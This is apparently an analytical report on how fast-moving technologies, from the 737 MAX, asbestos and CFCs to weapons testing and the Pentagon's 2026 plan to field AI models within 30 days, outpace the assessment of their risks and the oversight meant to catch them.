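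On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail control, and Boeing started work on new software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and cannot overpower the pilot.

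Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 0.27 fatal losses per million departures for the 737 MAX up to the end of 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 models. The MAX's two fatal losses both came in its first two years of service, so its rate in that period was far higher than 0.27.

The MAX took almost six years from launch to service, which does not look like a rushed project. Competition caused harm by giving Boeing a reason to present the aircraft as hardly changed, which saved customers money on training and reduced scrutiny of the part that had changed most. A long record of safe flights is good evidence about a new model only where it is the same as the old one. Downer's argument from stable designs therefore has a weakness in practice, because a manufacturer can use an old design's reputation to get a new feature approved.

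With both the Comet and the MAX, the second crash was easier to prevent than the first, because by then people knew that something was seriously wrong. They still flew the planes before removing the cause.

### Military flying

Armed forces accept more risk than airlines do, so their accidents should be considered separately. In February 1934, after a Senate investigation into favouritism, President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the government's airmail contracts with private airlines and ordered the Army to carry the mail. The Army had ten days to prepare. Klein counts 66 crashes and 12 deaths from the operation, which he attributes to severe winter weather and inadequate equipment. Few Army pilots had much experience flying at night or on instruments. Private companies were carrying the mail again by the spring.

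The Army was not using new technology. The airlines already had suitable aircraft and trained crews for these routes, but the Army could not acquire either in ten days. The margin was negative purely because of the pace of deployment. It is less clear how much of the toll was due to haste, since the weather was exceptionally bad and nobody knows how many crashes the airlines would have had.

The same thing happened on a vast scale in the Second World War. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, and the Army had to train crews just as quickly. Accidents within the continental United States killed about 15,000 people in the Army Air Forces between December 1941 and August 1945. Roughly 55,500 men died serving in Britain's Bomber Command, more than 8,000 of them in accidents.

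Even so, the American accident rate per flying hour fell by more than a quarter between 1943 and 1944. Some of the remedies were simple. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that bomber pilots were retracting the wheels after landing because the wheel and flap levers looked alike and were side by side. He had a small rubber wheel fixed to the wheel lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the mistake almost disappeared. Rapid expansion killed thousands of people, but it also produced evidence faster than any peacetime air force could. Governments accepted the deaths because they thought losing the war would be worse.

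### A ban before the aeroplane

In July 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments tried to regulate air warfare before the capability existed. They agreed to ban dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The danger was easy to foresee, since Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons with bombs against Venice in 1849.

Russia wanted a permanent ban, but the American delegate William Crozier proposed five years. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful, but that a later invention might strike precisely enough to shorten wars, and that nobody could yet judge such a weapon. The delegates accepted his limit. The ban took effect in 1900 and lapsed in 1905, the year the Wright brothers built their first practical aeroplane.

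A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in November 1911, and all the main powers bombed from the air in the First World War.

The margin was nominally positive, because the rule came before the danger. The ban failed because states gave up little by accepting it while bombing from the air hardly worked, and those with the most to gain abandoned it once bombing became more effective. Crozier reasoned sensibly that a temporary ban gives people time to learn before they decide, but the five years ended before there was anything to learn from. A ban that lasted until some years after the first working bomber would have fitted his argument better, although the major powers might have refused that too.

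### Why learning from accidents worked

Civil aviation could learn from its disasters because of what an air crash is like:

- **The loss is limited.** The worst accident in civil aviation, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. That is terrible, but it did not threaten a country or the industry's ability to try again.
- **The failure is visible.** A crash is obvious at once, whereas some chemicals cause cancers that doctors may not connect with them for decades.
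- **Investigators can find the cause.** There is wreckage and, since the 1960s, usually a flight recorder. In the United States, the investigators have worked separately from the FAA since 1967, so they can criticise the regulator.
- **Society can reverse its exposure.** A regulator can ground a fleet within days, and passengers can take another aircraft. The National Academies describe how the FAA orders changes to aircraft already in service when experience reveals a hazard.

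Downer would add that learning from accidents requires many similar machines in heavy use. He contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors. In 2011 the world had only about 400 working reactors, of many designs, and after each accident experts explained why it had little bearing on other plants. Historical estimates suggest one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. That is far more often than official assessments had predicted, but there have been too few accidents for engineers to refine a single design as they did with airliners.

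The speed of technical change matters most for this requirement. Suppose a hidden defect causes one crash in every 500,000 flights, and the fleet makes a million flights a year. On average, the first crash comes after six months. If the manufacturer replaced the design every three months, the defect would have only a 39% chance of causing a crash before the design was replaced, and what investigators learned from that crash might not apply to the next design. Copies of a single AI model are even more alike than two aircraft of the same type, but developers replace AI models much sooner than manufacturers replace aircraft designs.

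A technology that lacks one of these features may still be manageable, but the history of aviation is a poor reason to think so. The hardest feature to do without is limited losses, because people can't rely on learning from accidents if the first one could kill millions.

A common reply to this success story is that early aviation seems safe only in hindsight, and that people at the time accepted many deaths. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, about one for every million miles flown. Downer, in *Book Review*, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. By Boeing's count, accidents have killed more than 30,000 people on board commercial jets since 1959. Early pilots and passengers at least knew that flying was dangerous and chose to do it, unlike the people on the ground below them.

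The reply is correct that aviation learned from accidents that killed people, but not all of those deaths were necessary for it to learn. The Grand Canyon collision, the second Comet break-up and the second MAX crash all followed warnings that people could have acted on. The industry has also become much better at learning from failures that kill nobody. In October 2025 an A320 dropped suddenly in flight, injuring several passengers, and Airbus suspected that solar radiation had corrupted data in a flight-control computer. Four weeks later regulators required a fix on about 6,000 aircraft. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports Airbus' statement that only about 100 aircraft still needed the fix on 1 December, three days after the order.

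## Comparisons across many technologies

Nuclear weapons and aviation are too few cases to show whether the risks of fast-moving technologies are generally assessed less well than those of slow ones. Nobody seems to have collected the many cases needed for that comparison. The closest available sources are two European volumes on hazards that governments addressed late, a study of sudden jumps in technical performance, and economists' measurements of how long inventions take to spread.

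### How the "Late lessons" cases were chosen

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including asbestos, radiation, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what this cost or saved, and what later decision-makers could learn. The editors' summary chapter, *Twelve late lessons* (2001), reports that in many of the cases effective action came years or decades after someone had identified the problem, and in some over a century after.

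The choice of cases guarantees much of this result. The editors picked well-known hazards that governments and others had regarded as harmless before they proved harmful. They also wanted to include some false alarms and invited industry representatives to propose them, but found no suitable example. A second volume followed in 2013 and contained 20 historical and contemporary case studies, according to the sustainable development research institute IISD (2013). In one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

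That is some evidence that regulators seldom overreact, but it doesn't cover the more important missing cases, where somebody noticed a danger and dealt with it in time. These cases leave no victims and cause no scandal, so people rarely write chapters about them.

Most contributors had also taken part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, led the team that discovered the ozone hole. These contributors know the record very well, but they are not neutral about when the evidence became good enough to act on. The volumes therefore cannot show how often people ignore warnings, but they are much better evidence of how people spent the available time when things went wrong.

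### Asbestos

Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. According to *Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001), a London doctor saw a patient in 1899 who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his story. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

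The first health survey of British asbestos workers, published in 1930, found that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Researchers established a high risk of lung cancer in 1955 and in 1960 linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999.

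Asbestos changed little as a product during that century, and much of the exposure came long after the warnings. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands.

Technical change did make asbestos risks harder to assess in one way. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time a study had shown the harm done by the old dust levels, factories had reduced the dust. Managers could then reply that the findings no longer applied, a claim nobody could test for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

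Faster technological change would worsen the problem of delayed evidence. If a disease takes 25 years to appear and manufacturers change the process every five years, the evidence always concerns a process five versions old. This applies only to harms that take much longer to appear than the technology takes to change.

### PCBs and CFCs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are very stable chemicals that manufacturers put into electrical equipment, paints and sealants. Mass production began in 1929. By 1936 some workers had skin disease and liver damage, and in 1937 experimenters found the same effects in rats. Manufacturers and labour regulators learned of these results, but policy-makers paid no attention.

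Almost thirty years later, in 1966, the Swedish chemist Søren Jensen found unknown molecules in sea eagles, which he eventually identified as PCBs. In 1968 rice oil contaminated with PCBs poisoned about 1,800 people in Japan. Monsanto, a leading producer, publicly disputed that the residues in wildlife were PCBs. In 1969 it admitted in an internal plan that contamination had reached very remote parts of the world, but rejected ending production because that would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar". In 1972 Sweden banned the uses that released PCBs most freely, and American production ended in 1979. By then a large amount had escaped into soils, rivers and seas, where nobody could recover it.

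For decades, by contrast, nobody had a reason to worry about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The chemical company Du Pont started making them in 1930 as refrigerants that were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The United States issued rules against CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977. A European measure froze production capacity in 1980, but it had little effect because most plants were running well below capacity. In 1985 Farman's team reported far heavier ozone loss over Antarctica than anyone had predicted, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

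The pace of deployment clearly mattered for CFCs. The industry grew enormously in the 1960s, while the science needed to recognise the danger advanced independently of that growth. CFC-12, one of the main compounds, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so nobody could undo the releases once the warning came. If the industry had grown more slowly in the 1960s, CFCs would have done less damage by then.

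The preface to the first volume concludes that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. That fits asbestos and PCBs well, but not CFCs before 1974. In its second volume, the European Environment Agency also warns that industries are racing to introduce new technologies ever faster, with limited understanding of their effects. This may be true, but the dates for asbestos and PCBs do not support it, since in both cases decades passed and people made little use of that time.

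### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering developed much faster, and so did the response to its risks. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

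In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, which allowed many more laboratories to do such experiments. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked researchers around the world not to do certain experiments until experts had considered the hazards. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions, which would be stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

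Several things made this speed possible:

- **The people who saw the danger could stop the work.** Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them relied on public grants, which funders could withhold.
- **Nobody was selling anything yet.** A pause cost the researchers some months and perhaps a discovery, whereas Monsanto had a business to lose.
- **Much of the safeguard already existed.** Microbiologists had long used sealed cabinets and filtered air to handle dangerous germs. The main novelty was a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.
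- **The request was narrow.** The moratorium covered only some experiments, and the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons and wider ethical questions aside.

The feared harm never appeared, and American authorities began to relax their rules within a few years. Asilomar is therefore a weak test of whether quick controls work against a serious danger, though it does show that scientists can impose controls quickly. Critics also object that scientists largely regulated themselves and gave the public little say.

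As with recombinant DNA, scientists warned about supersonic airliners before a large industry had formed. In 1970 they feared that exhaust from the planned fleets would harm the ozone layer. The United States abandoned its programme, and the British, French and Soviet fleets together never exceeded 40 aircraft. Farman counts this as a warning that people heeded, though cost and noise also weighed against the aircraft.

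### The dates side by side

The table adds a nuclear case and an aviation case to the others. "Wide use" is approximate, and for fallout it means frequent testing of large weapons.

| Danger | First warning | Wide use | Effective safeguard | Years from warning to safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust | 1898 | About 1900 | 1999 (British ban) | 101 |
| PCBs | 1937 | 1930s | 1979 (end of US production) | 42 |
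| Nuclear fallout | 1940 | 1950s | 1963 (partial test ban) | 23 |
| Metal fatigue in the Comet | January 1954 | 1952 | April 1954 (withdrawal) | Under 1 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1980s | 1975 (Asilomar) | 4 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1960s | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 13 |

The two products that changed least, asbestos and PCBs, had the longest delays. Recombinant DNA was the only case in which the safeguard came before wide use. An early warning helped there, but it was not enough for fallout, where governments had more than ten years' notice and kept the warning secret.

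The later cases also benefited from better toxicology and from environmental agencies that did not exist in 1937, so the comparison does not show that fast technologies get better assessments. It is also biased toward shorter delays for later hazards. A book published in 2001 could report a delay of at most 27 years for a hazard first noticed in 1974, even if governments had still done nothing about it.

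The dates are also open to dispute. In 1899, doctors identified skin disease in workers who handled chlorinated chemicals related to PCBs, and the European Union ordered the elimination of PCBs 97 years later, in 1996. But the delay was four years, the same as for recombinant DNA, if it is counted from the Japanese poisoning to the Swedish ban.

The time taken to respond to CFCs also depends on which measure counts as effective. The early aerosol rules came 3 years after the warning of 1974, the original Montreal Protocol 13 years after it, and sufficiently strict controls 21 years after it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* describes an "immediate global response" to the warning, but Farman thinks that only the early aerosol rules were clearly precautionary. He notes that the original protocol did not guarantee that atmospheric chlorine would ever return to its level of the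 late 1970s. Governments did not agree on controls strict enough to achieve that until 1995.

A proper test would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, including those whose dangers were averted. People who did not know the outcomes would then date the warnings and safeguards. Without such a comparison group, the table can disprove the claim that slow progress ensures timely action, but it cannot measure the effect of speed.

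### Sudden jumps in performance

Rapid progress might do the most harm when a technology improves so abruptly that nobody has time to prepare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 37 historical trends and reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). The group measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress.

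Nuclear explosives show how this works. The usual measure is how much TNT would do the same job as a given mass of explosive:

1. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years.
2. An atomic bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500, which is 2,250 times the previous best and equal to about 11.1 further doublings.
3. At one doubling every 500 years, this progress would have taken about 5,600 years.

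Grace (2015) had earlier estimated the jump at around 6,000 years of progress. The figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If explosives had improved by the same amount each year, instead of by the same percentage, the jump would be worth about 3 million years. Grace found no clear jump in cost per unit of explosive power.

Ten events clearly advanced a technology by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, and five more did so by between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too irregular for the departures to mean much. The ten include the atomic bomb and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The flight was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, and AI Impacts (2015) estimates that it advanced the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean by 351 years. The first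 intercontinental missile advanced that speed by about another 500 years in 1957.

A jump on such a measure can be predictable. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. Anyone who followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A few physicists had twelve years' notice of even the bomb, the least expected of these advances, though the public had no warning.

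A jump in capability also does not always lead to rapid deployment. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in size, but its holds were never full. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

On average, each trend had 0.001 large jumps a year, or one every thousand years. At that rate, a given technology has about a 2% chance of such a jump in the next 20 years, and we would expect about two jumps across 100 separate trends in that time. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that might contain jumps.

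Because jumps are rare, people can usually get some warning of a new capability by extending its past trend. But smooth progress can still be very fast. After the 1940s, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, doubling about every 13 months. Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a jump, people may therefore have less time to prepare for the next advance than they would expect from the old trend.

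The study also measures the performance of technologies, not the harm they cause. Trends in the performance of refrigerants, for example, would not have revealed that CFCs destroy ozone. Forecasting a capability helps people assess its risks only if they already understand how it could be dangerous.

### How long inventions take to spread

If new technologies reach people sooner after their invention than they used to, there may be less time to find their dangers. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the delay between invention and adoption, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated when each country began to use each technology from how its use later grew. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

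The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has become much shorter. It averaged more than a century for steam and motor ships, but about 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. The lag was roughly four years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration occurred throughout the two centuries they studied, so it began long before digital technology.

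The figures for recent inventions have the same bias as the table of dangers. The modern internet dates from 1983 and the data end in 2003, so no measured lag could exceed 20 years. This limit probably explains only a small part of the difference, since nearly every country had some internet access by 2003.

An adoption lag also ends when a country first uses a technology, which may be long before most of its people do. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. So early adoption does not always bring heavy exposure, as the early figures on generative AI also showed.

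The lag also differs from the assessment window because it is an average across many countries. The first countries to adopt a technology may do so within a few years, before anyone has seen its effects. Later adopters can learn from their experience, and shorter lags reduce that advantage. But even a long lag helps only countries that use the time to learn. World production of asbestos was still about 2 million tonnes in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and most of its use has since moved to developing countries.

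## Weapons testing and military AI

Armed forces usually test a weapon for years before they use it, but in a war they have strong reasons to cut the testing short. As a result, people have sometimes been exposed to a weapon's risks before the tests were finished. But soldiers may also die for lack of a weapon that is still being tested.

### How armed forces assess a weapon

The United States publishes more about its weapons testing than most countries do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the main kinds of test in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The table also includes legal review, and the F-35 fighter as an example of how long testing can take.

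| Check | Who does it | Main question | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Manufacturer and government | Does the design work? | Usually years (F-35 flight tests: 2006–2018) |
| Operational testing | Government testers, with ordinary troops | Does it work in realistic combat conditions? | Weeks to years (F-35: 2018–2023) |
| Live-fire testing | Government | Does it survive hits and destroy its targets? | Spread over development |
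| Legal review | Government lawyers | Would using it break international law? | No reliable average |

The F-35 is an extreme case, but large weapons programmes are generally slow. In 2025 GAO reviewed 79 of them and found that the average expected time to deliver a first usable version was about 12 years. The average had been 10 years in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its rules to speed up such programmes.

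The legal review comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at military targets. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its own weapons since the 1970s.

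Article 36 sets no procedure or time limit for legal reviews of new weapons, and states rarely publish their reviews. A weapon that selects its own targets presumably takes far longer to review than a new rifle bullet, because lawyers need to know how often it selects the wrong ones. That information comes from testing, so a government that cuts its tests also weakens its legal review.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

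The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It had three serious defects, and the Navy needed almost two years of war to correct them:

1. **It ran about 10 feet too deep.** Testers had used practice warheads that were lighter than the real ones. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines in Australia fire torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the holes. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance accepted the result in August.
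2. **Its magnetic exploder was unreliable.** The exploder was supposed to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed under a ship's steel hull, but it often fired too early or not at all. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off in June 1943.
3. **Its contact exploder jammed.** A square hit, which crews regarded as a perfect shot, could crush the firing mechanism before it worked. Tests in Hawaii identified the fault in August 1943, and corrected torpedoes went to sea that autumn.

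Each defect helped to hide the next. While torpedoes ran too deep, crews could not tell whether the magnetic exploder would have worked at the right depth, and they learned little about the contact exploder as long as they relied on the magnetic one. The Bureau of Ordnance also tended to blame the crews for missing.

The Navy had more than enough time before the war to find the torpedo's defects. It had begun designing the torpedo a decade earlier, and the tests that finally exposed the defects took days. But it had tried the magnetic exploder with live explosive against a target only twice, in 1926, and one of the two torpedoes failed to go off. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and in peacetime the Navy did not want to blow them up. Secrecy also kept most crews from learning how the exploder worked.

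### The F-35

Haste is a better explanation for the F-35's troubles. The Pentagon signed the first production contract in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun, because planners expected computer simulation to catch most problems in advance. Engineers call this overlap of testing and production *concurrency*. When a test reveals a fault, the manufacturer has to correct the design and refit every aircraft already built.

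In 2013 GAO expected such refits to cost about $1.7 billion for the first ten production batches. The year before, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had called the early start to production "acquisition malpractice". In January 2018 the aircraft still had 966 known defects, including 111 that the Pentagon classed as threats to safety or another critical requirement. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had built about 1,000 aircraft by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

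The $1.7 billion is less than 1% of what the Pentagon expected to pay for the whole fleet. It leaves out the time aircraft spent in workshops and the missions they could not fly, but it suggests that the direct cost of refitting was bearable. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), an article by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, reports that GAO found operational testing to be a small part of a programme's cost, while concurrency caused significant cost, schedule and performance problems.

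The F-35's main upgrade, Block 4, was also more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Block 4 depends on new computers and software, which were three years behind schedule. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* reports that the Pentagon accepted jets with the new hardware before the upgrade was complete. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, even though production had started early.

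Some of the F-35's problems have causes other than concurrency. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) links the aircraft's low availability to shortages of spare parts, maintenance problems and heavy reliance on contractors. These would limit the availability of even a thoroughly tested aircraft.

### What late weapons cost

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay creates operational risk because soldiers waiting for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one or with none.

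A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose a new piece of equipment would save 10 lives a month, so delaying it for three more months of testing would lose 30 lives. Suppose also that it may have a hidden defect that would kill 100 people, and that the tests would certainly find it. If the chance of a defect is 20%, the tests save 20 lives on average and the army should not wait. If the chance is 40%, they save 40 and the army should wait. In practice nobody knows these numbers well, and the people who want the equipment may underestimate the chance of a defect.

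In February 2005, Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Roadside bombs were becoming the main killer of American troops, but the request made no progress for over a year. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles, called MRAPs, the Pentagon's top priority, and factories built thousands of them while testing continued. Officials credited the MRAP with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties across army units and found a smaller benefit. Replacing lightly protected trucks with armoured ones had clearly saved lives in infantry units, but replacing armoured trucks with MRAPs did not clearly save more. The more harmful delay was therefore probably the earlier one, in fitting ordinary armour to trucks, which needed little new technology or testing.

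In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes how leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the technology was mature, and kept most soldiers on slower muzzle-loaders. Research he cites suggests that this probably hurt the army's performance.

Field use can also reveal faults that tests miss. Engineers designed the Patriot missile system to shoot down aircraft and expected crews to move it often. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews left it running in one place for days to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. A tiny rounding error in its clock grew with every hour. After 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky.

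Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February, and the US Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 25 February, 14 days after the Israeli report, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The new software reached the battery there the next day, so the response took one day longer than the time available. This supports the claim that some faults appear only in real use, but it also shows that finding them this way is safe only if the correction reaches everyone quickly. Restarting the computer would have reset the error, but the Army had not told crews how often to do so.

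### Does testing cause the delays?

If testing were the main reason that weapons arrive late, cutting it would save a lot of time. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* addresses this directly. DOT&E is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational and live-fire testing independently of the programmes that develop the weapons. It studied 115 programmes that had been delayed by at least six months:

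| Reason that contributed to the delay | Programmes (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Tests revealed a performance problem that needed fixing | 87 |
| Problems with funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Problems with manufacturing, software, integration or quality | 61 |
| A cost increase large enough to trigger a special review | 34 |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 |

Most programmes were delayed for several reasons, and trouble conducting the tests was never the only one. In 49 programmes, operational testing revealed performance problems, and in 17 of these, developmental testing had found none. Problems first found in operational testing tended to come with longer delays, probably because the design was hard to change by then, although this result was only of borderline statistical significance.

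DOT&E was defending its own work and examined only delayed programmes, so its study cannot show how often testing delays weapons programmes in general. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a separate audit, similarly found that oversight had led to few significant disputes and "limited program cost and schedule increases".

Some of the testing could still be faster. In a 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short cycles, using detailed computer models of the weapon and asking its users for feedback throughout. GAO found that the Pentagon largely left these practices out of its policies for the programmes that account for most of its weapons spending. Adopting them would shorten the response time without removing a safeguard.

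### Fewer people to oversee the tests

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks weapons tests, to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its staff. He expected this to save $300 million a year. He argued that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

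The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there are now almost four programmes for each authorised post, compared with about two before the cuts. This ratio is rough, since programmes differ in size and the posts include administrators. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the fall does not simply reflect lost oversight.

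Weapons programmes meant to move fastest receive the least oversight. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. Some of its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests legally required for major programmes.

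All this is good evidence that the capacity to find defects has fallen. Defense News notes that GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem as a result. Such cases might take years to appear, and some might never be recorded because fewer people are checking.

### The 30-day target for AI models

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It directs the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models in future.

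The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by law. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users and designers intend.

The target does not require skipping tests, and it covers very different uses. One of the strategy's projects gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will presumably use them for office work. Another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill people. Thirty days may be ample for office work but far too short for battle management.

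Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 90 days and the Pentagon deploys each one 30 days after its release. Each model is then in use for 90 days before its successor replaces it. The table shows how much of that time passes before the model's evaluation is finished.

| Length of evaluation from public release | Days in use before it is finished | Share of the model's service |
|---|---|---|
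| 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 30 | One third |
| 120 days | 90 | All of it |

In the last case, testers finish their work on the day the model is retired. Their results would still be useful if the next model behaved in much the same way. Testers can also start earlier if they get access before release, and companies run their own tests. But a company cannot easily test how its model behaves inside a classified targeting system.

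The strategy also makes legal review harder. A language model that recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, so states may disagree about whether Article 36 covers it. If it does, lawyers might have to repeat their review every few months, because a new model could change how the whole system chooses targets.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise the reasoning behind this kind of policy. They argue that talk of an arms race with China has led people to accept lower safety standards for military AI than for earlier dangerous technologies. Nuclear engineers worked out how much risk the public would accept and judged designs against that limit. AI has no agreed limit of this kind, so even a careful evaluation cannot show that a system is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West also think unreliable AI would weaken the United States against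 the rivals it is racing.

They treat the race as largely a pretext. This is the weakest part of their case, because China is plainly developing military AI. But a real rival does not make every shortcut worthwhile, and people can misjudge a rival's progress, as the Americans did with the German bomb programme.

### Oversight of military AI

The Pentagon has a programme, Responsible AI, for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, found that the programme faced problems with staffing and collaboration. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by that month.

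Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. The January strategy cannot have caused the council's lapse, which began more than a year earlier and which officials blamed on other priorities. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

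GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or taken steps to do so. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. These were ten selected projects out of 378, so they cannot show how common the gaps are.

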